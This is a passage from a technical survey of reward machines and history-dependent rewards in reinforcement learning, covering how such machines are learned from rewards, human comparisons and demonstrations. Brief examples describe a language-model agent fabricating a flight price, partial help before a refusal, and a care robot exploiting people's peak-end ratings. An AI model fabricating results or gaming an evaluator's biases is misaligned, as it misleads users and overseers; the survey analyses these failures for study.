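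Alinejad and colleagues tested both versions on four grid games, a hilly terrain with limited energy, and a warehouse task with a 12-dimensional state. They compared the two versions with hand-written rewards, a reward machine and other methods based on automata or temporal logic, measuring reward per step of experience. The dynamic version eventually did best in two of the grid games, and both versions were competitive in the other two. In the terrain and warehouse tasks, both versions beat all the alternatives.

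But the comparison with reward machines is hard to interpret. The main text describes a machine that gives +1 for progress and −0.1 per step, while the appendix lists +5 for progress, −1 for a subgoal out of order and +10 at the end. The agent also trained on the machine with ordinary Q-learning, whereas Toro Icarte and colleagues reuse experience for other nodes. The experiment therefore shows only that learned rewards can beat one reward machine with hand-set rewards.

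A second scoring method gives each of the automaton's transitions a value, taken from an agent trained in a simpler environment, and adds these up. On 200 runs of one grid game, the scores correlated with the reward earned (r = 0.87) and with the number of subgoals completed (ρ = 0.92). Continuing from the end of higher-scoring runs led to success 94% of the time, against 73% for lower-scoring ones. The scores therefore track progress, but the automaton used for scoring also defines what counts as progress, and nobody compared the rankings with a person's.

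Alinejad and colleagues also prove that the learned policy is nearly optimal for the true goal, but the proof depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the learned return is numerically close to the true return on most trajectories. A ranking cannot ensure this because, as Drago and colleagues showed, it does not determine the sizes of the utilities.

The simple score also leaves out part of the coffee goal. Suppose two runs each deliver one requested cup and end in the same place, but one also delivers a cup that nobody wanted. Both runs completed the same subgoals and are equally far from the next one, so they get the same score. The automaton can detect the unwanted delivery, but the score has no term for it, so the learned reward isn't trained to discourage it.

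## Learning a reward machine from observed rewards

Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward after every step but is not given the rule that determines it. The rewards might come from a person who rates each step by feel, or from old software whose code nobody can read. The robot can look for the rule by applying the paired-history test to its own records. If the same continuation earns different rewards after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the reward machine. Learning methods differ in how they collect such pairs and in what information they require beforehand.

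### From three traces to two nodes

Suppose the robot can detect the events "asked" and "delivered", and has recorded three runs. Steps without events are left out:

| Trace | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivered, delivered | −1, −1 |
| 2 | asked, delivered, delivered | 0, +1, −1 |
| 3 | asked, asked, delivered | 0, 0, +1 |

These traces contain deliveries after five different histories:

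| History before the delivery | Reward for delivering |
|---|---|
| none | −1 |
| delivered | −1 |
| asked, delivered | −1 |
| asked | +1 |
| asked, asked | +1 |

The first three histories cannot share a node with the last two, so the machine needs at least two nodes. Two are enough, because with the first three at $u_0$ and the last two at $u_1$, the traces give the coffee reward machine that the designer wrote by hand, except that no trace shows what happens when a request and a delivery occur at the same time.

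As in the paired-history test, equal rewards prove much less than different ones. Suppose the person wants one cup for every request. The histories "asked" and "asked, asked" then need different nodes, but this would not change any of the three traces. The robot would have to deliver two cups after two requests to detect the difference. Until then, the two-node machine is a guess based on a preference for small machines.

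### Choosing which histories to test

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds the missing tests systematically by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks which rewards a given sequence of events would earn. In an *equivalence query*, it asks whether a proposed machine is correct, and if not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the machine gives the wrong rewards. The learner keeps a table like the one above, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and assigns histories to different nodes if their rows differ. The number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples.

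Rens and Raskin use the environment as the teacher. Their agent knows the transition probabilities, can detect the relevant events and can return to its starting state at any time. To answer a membership query, it has to make the query's events happen in order. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute the plan most likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1 - \alpha)^n$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, 50 attempts give a 92% chance. The coffee robot might need many attempts to test "asked, asked, delivered", because it can't make the person ask.

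The agent replaces equivalence queries by acting on its current machine until a reward contradicts it. An expert also names an average reward per step that the agent should be able to reach. If even the best policy under the current machine falls short of this figure, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Rens and colleagues prove that, if the expert's figure is achievable, the agent will reach it in the long run with probability 1. This guarantee covers only performance, so the machine may still be wrong about histories that the agent's policy avoids. If the expert's figure is too high, the agent may go on looking for counterexamples forever.

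The agent learned the correct machine in three small simulated worlds. It needed an average of 835 membership queries for a treasure hunt, 850 for a grid puzzle and 6,060 for an office, where a robot had to take mail or a doughnut to whichever of two people had requested it. The learned machine was smaller than the one Rens and colleagues had written, because theirs contained two pairs of interchangeable nodes. Their method also beat a neural network, but the network received only counts of past events, not their order.

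### Learning while acting

In Gaon and Brafman's method, the agent learns an automaton that reads its states and actions directly and accepts exactly the histories that end in a reward. The agent does not need to know the transition probabilities or have event labels. It does need a separate automaton for each kind of reward and must be able to tell the kinds apart. Rewards must also be free of noise.

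The agent learns to act with either Q-learning or *R-max*, which explores by assuming that any action it hasn't tried enough leads to the highest reward. It learns the automaton with either L* or *EDSM*, which arranges all recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose rewards do not conflict.

L* worked much better when the agent only had to choose between levers, with a reward for pulling lever 1 four times and then lever 3. The agent could produce any sequence of pulls, so membership queries were easy to answer. The second test was a 5 × 5 grid with two stains to clean and two fruits to collect, where a move went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. When picking fruit earned a reward only after the robot had cleaned all the stains, R-max with EDSM came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps. It took about 2 million when given the correct automaton. L* made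 little progress because the robot could rarely reproduce the sequences L* needed. L* did better than EDSM when the reward was for picking fruit immediately after two moves to the right. No combination of learning algorithms found the best policy when both rewards were present.

Gaon and Brafman prove that the L* versions converge to an optimal policy, provided that the underlying learning algorithm does so and keeps trying every action. The proof relies on the agent repeating each membership query until it succeeds. In their experiments, the agent gave up after a fixed number of attempts and recorded the sequence in the table as unrewarded, so it could mislabel a rewarded sequence that was merely rare. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, describe an alternative in which the agent trains a second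 policy to produce the queried events in order.

### Searching for the smallest machine

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns a reward machine without membership queries. The agent trains with its current reward machine and stores every trace whose rewards contradict it. A constraint solver then looks for a one-node machine that reproduces all the stored rewards. If none exists, it tries two nodes, then three, and so on. For the three coffee traces, the solver would find that no one-node machine fits and then find the two-node machine.

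Corazza and colleagues, who build on this method, set out how to encode the search. The variable $d_{p,\ell,q}$ is true if label $\ell$ leads from node $p$ to node $q$, and $x_{\lambda,p}$ is true if the machine is at $p$ after the label sequence $\lambda$. The two must agree:

$$x_{\lambda,p} \wedge d_{p,\ell,q} \rightarrow x_{\lambda\ell,q}.$$

Other constraints require each node to have exactly one successor for every label and the outputs to match the observed rewards. The method needs event labels and noise-free rewards. With both, it converges to an optimal policy, and it did as well as the newer method in Corazza and colleagues' two noise-free tests.

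In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) have the solver find the events too. They look for reward conflicts, where the same state, action and next state earn different rewards. An integer program, which optimises over whole-number variables, assigns a reward machine node before and after every recorded step. The same step from the same node must always lead to the same next node and reward. Among the machines that resolve every conflict with the fewest nodes, the program selects one with the fewest *hidden triggers*, the steps that move the machine to a different node.

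The coffee robot's runs A and B conflict at the delivery, so they must be at different nodes by then. Only their first steps differ, so one of those steps must be a trigger. The program could equally well choose the step where the robot leaves while the person is asking or the one where it leaves in silence. Even if it chooses correctly, it has learned only about that particular step. Hearing a request in the kitchen is a different step, so the program would need separate evidence for it, whereas a label such as "asked" would cover both.

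Hyde and Santos tested the method on four office tasks, and their agent learned to perform all of them optimally. Total solving time averaged 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee and about 12,000 seconds for visiting four rooms in order. Their theorem guarantees only that the learned model preserves the rewards on the recorded trajectories. To save time, they assumed that the reward machine never returns to a node it has left. The reward machine for the coffee example does return to earlier nodes, so their version would have to add nodes as the run continues. If requested and unrequested deliveries alternate ten times, it would need at least ten nodes instead of two.

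### Noise that looks like memory

The person in the earlier example gives requested coffees ratings that vary between 0.5 and 1.5. If two cups delivered after the same events earn 0.8 and 1.3, a solver that requires exact matches will keep trying larger machines and never find one that fits. If instead the person asked once before the first cup and twice before the second, a larger machine can fit both ratings, but its extra node captures only noise in the ratings.

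Corazza and colleagues solve this by learning a stochastic reward machine, whose outputs are distributions. The learner must know a bound $\epsilon$ on the noise. The solver accepts an average output $o$ if every reward $r$ observed for that output satisfies $|o - r| \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, any output from 0.8 to 1.3 fits both cups, while the −1 for an unrequested cup still requires a separate node. When a trace contradicts the current machine, the learner first tries to adjust the outputs and searches for a new structure only if that fails. It then re-estimates each output as the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards consistent with the machine.

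The learned machine provably converges to one with the correct average rewards, and the agent to an optimal policy, provided that noise doesn't hide real differences in reward. If requested coffees earn between 0.5 and 1.5 but late ones always earn 0.6, the learner may treat a late coffee as an ordinary one with a low rating.

In ten trials each of a mining task and a farming task with noisy rewards, the method learned optimal policies, while the exact method of Xu's team timed out. A third method replayed each contradictory run several times and averaged the rewards. It learned more slowly in the mining task and got stuck in the farming task, where the agent rarely saw the same run twice.

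Raising the noise bound does not solve the problem of requests the robot never heard. In run C, the corridor request makes a delivery earn +1 after the same recorded events that led to −1 in run B. To treat both rewards as noise around one output, the learner needs a bound of at least 1. But an output of 0 then fits every delivery, requested or not, so the smallest consistent machine has a single node and the robot no longer remembers even the requests it heard.

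Velasquez and colleagues deal with chance by comparing how often each reward occurs. In their example, a coffee machine produces weak coffee 10% of the time, and the office rejects it with a reward of 0. Their version of L* treats two histories as different only if the frequencies of some reward differ by more than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N'}}\right),$$

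where $N$ and $N'$ count the observations after each history and $\alpha$ here sets the confidence level. To distinguish this coffee machine from one that never fails, the learner needs about 740 deliveries from each at $\alpha = 0.05$. Velasquez and colleagues set $\alpha = 1/M^3$, where $M$ is the total number of samples, which raises the requirement to more than 5,000.

### Memory for what happens next

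An agent may also need memory to predict its surroundings, even if no reward depends on what it remembers. For example, the coffee machine locks after ten cups, so the agent has to count cups to predict when it will lock.

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, learn a separate *transition machine*, which reads the same event labels as a reward machine but outputs the agent's next observation instead of a reward. In their example, an agent that observes only which room it is in must fetch a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The reward depends only on whether the agent has visited the toilet before it sits down, so the reward machine needs only two nodes. To know whether the door will open, the agent also needs to remember whether it has the key.

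Their algorithm merges branches of a tree of recorded traces, much as EDSM does. It learns the transition machine first and adds its current node to each observation before learning the reward machine. Otherwise, an action that earns a reward only when a door opens would look like evidence for extra reward memory. In three small grid worlds, the average solving times were:

| Grid | Wu and colleagues | Hyde and Santos | Hidden Markov model method |
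|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 104 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 seconds | about 5,500 seconds | over 6,000 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 seconds | timed out | timed out |

On a 25 × 25 grid with 1,000 traces, the algorithm found seven transition nodes and two reward nodes. When Wu and colleagues left the transition node out of the observations, the reward machine grew to 218 nodes. With 10,000 traces, the machine still had 15 nodes.

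The algorithm provably finds the smallest correct machines if the traces cover every node and transition and contain a conflict between any two histories that need different nodes. It also requires a deterministic environment, so it doesn't apply to an office where the robot can't predict when people will ask for coffee.

### Histories the agent never tries

These methods can use only conflicts that the agent has recorded, and the agent's own learning can keep it from finding any. Suppose the coffee robot's first few deliveries are all unrequested and earn −1. A one-node machine that gives −1 for every delivery fits the data, and the best policy under it is never to deliver. The robot will then find no conflict unless it explores. If it chooses one of its six actions at random one time in ten, it delivers on about one in 60 occasions when it stands in the office with coffee. If a tenth of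 those occasions follow a request, it earns +1 on about one occasion in 600.

Early success can also mislead an agent. Gaon and Brafman report that once their agents found one reward, they tended to repeat the same path and miss other rewards. In a task where Hyde and Santos let the agent collect coffee and mail in either order, some agents settled on one order and learned a machine with too few nodes. Such an agent performs perfectly, but its machine omits the other order, which the person would also have accepted. Ordinary exploration does little to fix this because it aims to try every action in every state, while the missing evidence may require a particular sequence of actions.

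### Rewards from a person at every step

In all these experiments, software supplied the rewards. Gaon and Brafman's robot took 25 million steps in each grid experiment. A person who rated one step per second would need about 289 days without a break. Membership queries would take less time, but a person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,060 queries in the office would need about 50 hours. If that person got tired or answered inconsistently, an answer could add a spurious node.

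The person could save effort by giving only a total reward at the end, but this makes the machine much harder to learn. Hyde and Santos tested this with a simulated breakfast task in which the agent had to cook, eat and leave. The solver needed about six stored trajectories and 4.4 seconds with rewards along the way, but about 22 trajectories and 1,103 seconds with only the total. When the agent also had to wash up, the solver took 154 seconds with rewards along the way, but with only the total it had not found a stable solution after more than 100,000 seconds.

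## Learning from people's judgements of whole trajectories

Scoring a short recording, or picking the better of two, takes a person much less effort than rating every step. But the learner then has only one judgement per run to work out what to remember from, and the exact solvers are poorly suited to this. Researchers who work with human judgements therefore tend to replace the reward machine with a neural network, which fits the data approximately and needs no event labels.

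### One score per run

In the model of Early and colleagues, where each reward depends on a hidden memory $h$, the person supplies only the total score $G$ for a run. From $N$ scored runs $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$, the learner looks for a reward function $R'$, an update rule $\delta'$ and an initial memory $h'_0$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( G(\xi_i) - \sum_t R'(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}, h'_{i,t+1}) \Big)^2.$$

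The memory is a short list of numbers instead of a node. A *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) carries this list from one step to the next and learns what to add to it and what to erase.

Scores for whole runs can fail to show that a reward needs memory. Suppose the coffee robot's data contain only two kinds of run: an unrequested delivery, which scores −1, and a one-step request followed by a delivery, which scores +1. A Markov reward of +2 for the step in which the person asks and −1 for any delivery reproduces both scores. A robot trained on this reward would never deliver, because every delivery lowers its total by 1. The data can reveal the mistake only if they include a run with an unanswered request. The fitted reward gives that run a score of 2, but the person gives it 0.

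Early and colleagues compared four models, three of them with memory. The simplest recurrent model predicts the total reward from its memory after the last step. To get a reward for step $t$, it subtracts its predicted total after step $t-1$ from its predicted total after step $t$, the same subtraction Bowling and colleagues used to turn a utility over histories into rewards. But this model trains only on complete runs, so its predictions for partial runs can be poor. The other two recurrent models predict a reward at every step and add up the rewards. One computes each reward from its memory alone. The other also uses the current state and action directly, so its memory needs to store only the past.

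They tested the models on five tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and its state holds only its position. Besides the treasure zone whose reward changes sign after 50 steps, there is a treasure zone that moves from side to side, one that pays only if the agent has collected a key, and one that pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The fifth task is a simulated lunar lander. On the key task, the mean squared errors over ten repeats were:

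| Model | Error in returns | Error in rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Total read from the final memory | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Rewards from the memory | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Rewards from the memory, state and action | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The model without memory is typically wrong by about 2.8 points per run, and the last model by about 0.6. The model that reads the total from the final memory predicts returns best on this task, but it is hardly better than the model without memory at predicting rewards, which the agent learns from. Averaged over the five tasks, the last model was best at predicting both returns and rewards.

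### Giving the agent the memory as well

At each step, the trained network sends the agent a reward and adds its own memory to the agent's state. The agent needs the memory as much as the reward, for the same reason that the agent with a restraining bolt needs to see the automaton's node. Agents that received the true reward but not the memory did poorly. Agents trained with the best of the four models came closest in performance to agents that had both the true reward and the true memory.

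In the lunar lander task, the lander has to touch down, spend 50 steps on the pad, take off again and hover. Agents trained with the best model learned to hover and earned more of the true reward than agents trained directly on it. Agents trained with the other two recurrent models almost never hovered. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory and rewards are easier to learn from than the true ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how easily an agent can learn from the model than of how accurately the model captures the goal. The scored runs also came from agents trained on the true reward, so they already included successful behaviour that a designer without that reward would have had to find another way.

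Software scored all of these runs by calculating exact totals, which are more informative than most people's ratings would be. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped the scores of randomly chosen runs. With one exception, the best model outperformed the memoryless model trained on perfect scores until the noise level reached at least 30%. This is reassuring about careless mistakes, but if people consistently give too much weight to the end of a recording, collecting more scores will not average out their errors.

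### Choosing between two recordings

Most work with real people asks for comparisons instead of scores. The usual model assumes that the person adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to choose the clip with the higher sum:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}.$$

If the sums are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either clip. If they differ by 2, the person chooses the clip with the higher sum 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

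Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed two parts of this model. They let each reward depend on everything that has happened so far in the clip, and they let some moments count more than others. A clip's score becomes

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

where the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. Their network is a transformer, which processes a sequence by letting each position draw on information from others. One layer computes $\hat r_t$ from the steps up to $t$. A second layer computes the weights from the whole clip, so a later event can change how much an earlier one counts. Suppose a clip has rewards of 1, 1, −6 and 1, where −6 is a collision. With equal weights the score is −0.75. If the collision has a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the score is −3.9.

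Kim and colleagues trained this model, a Markov reward and an LSTM reward like that of Early and colleagues on the same human comparisons. They then trained agents on each reward and measured how well the agents did the intended task. The averages over eight runs were:

| Tasks | Hand-written task reward | Markov reward | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way through mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
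| Running and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The transformer had the best average of the three learned rewards in every group, though not in every task. The reason is less clear, because reaching a place in a maze or lifting an object does not seem to require much memory. The LSTM reward, which has memory but weights every step equally, was only slightly better than the Markov reward in the mazes and was worse with the robot arm. The transformer's advantage may therefore come from how it weights the steps, or from a better network, rather than from goals that depend on history.

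Clips also limit which memories a learner can acquire. If the clips of the coffee robot's runs A and B both start at step 1, after the request, they are identical and people have no reason to prefer either. When the transformer later rewards an agent, its input covers only as many recent steps as a clip contained, so an earlier request can't affect the reward. The transformer also adds no memory to the agent's state, so a coffee robot trained this way could receive the correct reward for each delivery and still lack the information it needs to decide when to deliver.

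### What a learner can guarantee from comparisons

Theoretical work asks how much a learner loses while it is still finding out what people want. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, consider a learner that runs two policies in each round and is told only which of the two trajectories the person prefers. They give a trajectory $\tau$ the score

$$s(\tau) = \phi(\tau) \cdot w,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ known features of the whole trajectory and $w$ contains their unknown weights. The features need not be sums over steps. For the coffee robot, they could be the numbers of requested and unrequested deliveries, with weights of +1 and −1.

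The best policy may depend on the entire history, and there are far too many such policies to try. The coffee robot has 12 × 6 × 12 = 864 combinations of first state, first action and second state, so there are $6^{864}$ ways to choose the second action alone. But a policy is worth considering only if it is optimal for some $w$, and $w$ has only $d$ components. Pacchiano and colleagues use this to show that the relevant set of policies is manageable. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its total loss over $T$ rounds is at most of order

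$$|S|\,H\,d\,\log(T/\delta)\,\sqrt{T},$$

apart from further logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of a trajectory and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. The average loss per round therefore roughly halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. They prove a similar guarantee for unknown transition probabilities. The weakness is that somebody has to supply the features. A designer who counts requested deliveries has already decided that requests matter and built the memory for them, so the learner only has to find how much each kind of delivery is worth.

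In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) model memory as part of the human evaluator's internal state. A person reading a chatbot's answer may become amused, frustrated or more confident that it makes sense, and this state affects their next rating. The learner sees the text and the ratings but not the internal state.

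Treating the whole history as the state would again make the number of states grow exponentially. Kausik and colleagues avoid part of this growth by using the fact that only the rewards depend on the history. The learner can still pool all its experience to estimate how actions change the ordinary state, and the part of its loss that comes from this estimate grows only polynomially with the length of an episode. The rest of the loss depends on how complicated the evaluator's reactions can be.

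Asking for judgements during a run can greatly reduce the number of tries needed to learn a task. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock that clicks after each digit if all digits so far are correct. With four digits, ten options for each and clicks that are always audible, a person needs at most 40 tries. If they find out only whether the whole combination was right, they may need 10,000. This number grows exponentially with the number of digits, and Kausik and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such growth when feedback comes only at the end. Even with frequent feedback, an algorithm benefits only if it uses what it learned about early steps when it learns about later ones. They prove a guarantee of this benefit for GOLF, an existing algorithm that learns the values of actions directly, but not for their own method, which estimates rewards and transitions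 separately.

Kausik and colleagues also found a problem with treating "the first run beat the second" as a reward and maximising it. The surest way to maximise it is to pair a good policy with a terrible one, so half the runs that people see stay terrible however long the learning lasts. To avoid this, they choose both policies from those that could still be the best, and run the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

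These guarantees assume that the evaluator's internal state follows from the observed run and does not affect what happens next. The first assumption fails if a delayed train has put the evaluator in a bad mood, and the second fails if the evaluator gets frustrated and walks out of the office. Kausik and colleagues did not test any of this on people.

### Long runs by language-model agents

When a language model works as an agent, it may search, call software tools and react to the results over dozens of turns. A reward based only on its last message can easily be wrong, because the quality of that message can depend on earlier turns. "The cheapest flight costs £90" may look like a good answer, but it is a fabrication unless the search tool returned that price. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of paired trajectories to test whether automatic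 judges detect such differences. In some pairs, the worse trajectory follows a plan that the user has since changed, repeats a failed call without fixing it, or refuses a harmful request only after helping with part of it.

Here the agent and its judge can both take all the text so far as input, so the state is the whole history and the reward is Markov. But the judge still has to identify which parts of the history are relevant. Wang and colleagues tested reward models that output a score, reward models that write out their reasoning, and general language models acting as judges, and all three did much worse on long trajectories. A complete history therefore does not guarantee that the learned reward depends on the right parts of it.

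The reference answers came mostly from language models too. Three of them scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 using written criteria, further checks removed unclear cases, and a separate judge confirmed which trajectory in each pair was better. Two people then independently compared 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's $\kappa$ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. This shows that the criteria are clear enough to apply. Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation that the labels are reliable, but it does not show how often the language models applied the criteria correctly.

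### Judging a clip by where it leads

A person may also consider what would happen after the clip ends. Suppose a van loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its destination, five steps away. One clip shows the van taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, but most people would surely prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare clips by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

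$$V^*(s_0) - \Big( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n) \Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the best return obtainable from a state. For the clip towards the destination, this is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. For the other, it is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If regret replaces the summed rewards in the usual choice formula, people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited online, who watched a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. The participants first learned these rewards as amounts of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On comparisons held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.62 for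 summed reward and 0.57 for regret.

The regret model clearly fits better, but neither model fits well. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the other model. The difference mattered mainly when data were scarce. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, but both models always did with about 180 or more.

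Knox and colleagues taught the participants a Markov goal, yet summed Markov rewards described their choices poorly. A poor fit is therefore not enough to show that a goal depends on history the state leaves out. The person may instead be thinking about what comes after the clip.

This kind of mistake can be fairly harmless. When outcomes are deterministic, each step lowers regret, measured against the value at the start, by $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$. This has the form of the shaping rewards described earlier, so a learner that mistakes it for the reward can still find the right behaviour if the person's idea of $V^*$ is correct.

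In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show how a person's false belief can mislead a system that learns rewards from their preferences. A robot should reach a treasure quickly, and a person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the real grid, and assumes that the person does too, concludes that the left edge itself is valuable.

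Their remedy is to score a clip as

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, attributes the mistaken belief to $V$, and trains the agent on $r$ alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the person's long-run preferences if a Markov reward expresses them and the person judges every clip by imagining its continuation under the same beliefs. (They also assume that, under those beliefs, the starting state does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.) For the coffee robot, $r$ and $V$ would both need the bit for outstanding requests, since a clip that ends with the robot holding coffee promises +1 in one case and nothing in the other.

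### The person's goal or the person's judgement

The hidden memory in Early and colleagues' model can also represent a bias in how the person turns moments into a score. The equations are the same whether the memory represents a bias or something the person wants, but a designer may need to treat the two differently.

The best-known bias of this kind is the *peak-end rule*: people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students go through two trials. In one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 students chose the longer one.

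If every second of cold water has a negative reward, the longer trial must have the lower return, since it is the shorter trial plus 30 more seconds of cold water. A Markov learner could explain people's choice of the longer trial only by inferring that they enjoy water at 15°C. A learner with memory can instead score each trial by the average discomfort of its worst and last moments. Suppose the discomfort is 8 at first and falls to 6 by the end of the longer trial. The average is then 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, which matches the choice. The learner needs to remember only the worst moment so far and the latest one.

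An agent that maximises such a judgement will exploit it. Suppose a care robot can keep somebody's comfort at 6 out of 10 for ten hours, or at 2 for nine hours and then at 9 for the last hour. The first day has a higher total than the second (60 against 27) but a lower peak-end score (6 against 9). A robot that maximises a reward learned from the person's evening ratings would choose the second kind of day every time.

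There is still a case for reproducing the judgement. People live with their memories for much longer than with the experience, and somebody planning a holiday may reasonably accept some duller days in exchange for a splendid last one. A designer who "corrects" this preference replaces the person's choice with their own theory of what is good for that person. Attention to extremes is also not always a bias. In Wang and colleagues' criteria for safety refusals, the worst unsafe episode decides the label for the whole trajectory, however well the agent behaved otherwise. This peak rule is deliberate, and a learner that averaged the worst episode with the rest would get the goal wrong.

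Correcting a judgement is most justified when the person would withdraw it after seeing how it came about. If the students had seen the two trials described side by side, with the durations and temperatures, many might well have picked the shorter one. A designer can test for this by showing people the hour-by-hour record of both days and asking whether they stand by their ratings. Another check is to add a quiet minute to the end of a recording. This changes the last moment but not whether a coffee was requested, so it should hardly change a preference that comes from the goal. The check is less useful for goals that concern timing, because a quiet minute may be a real delay.

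Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should pursue the biased judgement or the unbiased one, but they argue that the model has to include the bias either way. That seems right, because a learner that ignores the bias will build it into the reward without anybody noticing. But including the bias in the model is not enough to remove it from the reward. Kim and colleagues use their transformer's weights to explain people's choices, then train the agent on the unweighted rewards. This would correct for the bias if the weights contained all of it and nothing else. However, a collision with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of −2 lowers a clip's score as much as one with a weight of 0.1 and a reward of −10, and an agent trained on the second reward will go much further to avoid collisions.

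## Learning a reward machine from demonstrations

Sometimes the learner gets no scores or comparisons and can only watch someone do the task. Suppose the coffee robot follows a human assistant around the office. It records where the assistant goes and detects requests and deliveries, but it cannot see what the assistant remembers. In 2025, Shehab and colleagues showed how to infer a reward machine from this kind of record. They note that earlier methods using only observed events handled only single-stage tasks, such as reaching one goal.

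### Different choices mean different nodes

The assistant chooses actions according to the state $s$ and the current node $u$. The robot can't observe $u$, but it can observe $\sigma$, the sequence of event labels so far. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as a function of $s$ and $\sigma$, which they call the *prefix tree policy*:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi_{\text{aug}}\big(a \mid s, \delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)\big).$$

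Here $\pi_{\text{aug}}$ is the assistant's policy on the augmented state, and $\delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)$ is the node that the machine reaches by reading $\sigma$ from its initial node.

If two label sequences lead to the same node, the assistant must choose each action in a given state with the same probability after either one. The method therefore relies on finding an action whose probability in some state differs between two sequences, which shows that they lead to different nodes. Suppose the assistant is in the hall without coffee, and nobody is asking at the moment. They go to the kitchen 80% of the time if a request is outstanding and 20% if not, so the two histories need different nodes. This is the paired-history test with the assistant's choices instead of the person's answers. Again, finding no difference proves little, because an assistant can behave identically at two different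 nodes.

Shehab and colleagues assume that the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. With the weight they give this bonus in their experiments, the action probabilities are

$$\pi_{\text{aug}}(a \mid s, u) = \frac{e^{q(s,u,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(s,u,a')}},$$

where $q$ is the expected return, including future bonuses, from taking action $a$ and behaving in the same way afterwards. Better actions are more likely, but none has zero probability.

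This randomness helps the learner. In the earlier example, delivering coffee earned +3 after an urgent request and +1 after an ordinary one. An assistant who always took the best action would deliver both times, so the learner couldn't tell the two rewards apart. If delivering and keeping the cup were the only options and nothing came afterwards, the noisy assistant would deliver 95% of the time after the urgent request and 73% after the ordinary one.

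### From pairs of histories to a machine

The next step is to find a machine that never sends the two sequences in any distinguishing pair to the same node, so a single pair rules out a one-node machine. Shehab and colleagues write this as a *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT) problem, a search for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. The encoding resembles the one that Corazza and colleagues use to find a machine that reproduces observed rewards, and the solver again adds nodes until a machine fits.

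For the coffee robot, suppose that steps without events leave the node unchanged, and ignore the case of a request and a delivery at the same moment. The robot compares the assistant's behaviour in the hall after different events. With two nodes, four pairs settle the whole machine:

| Behaviour differs between | What follows |
|---|---|
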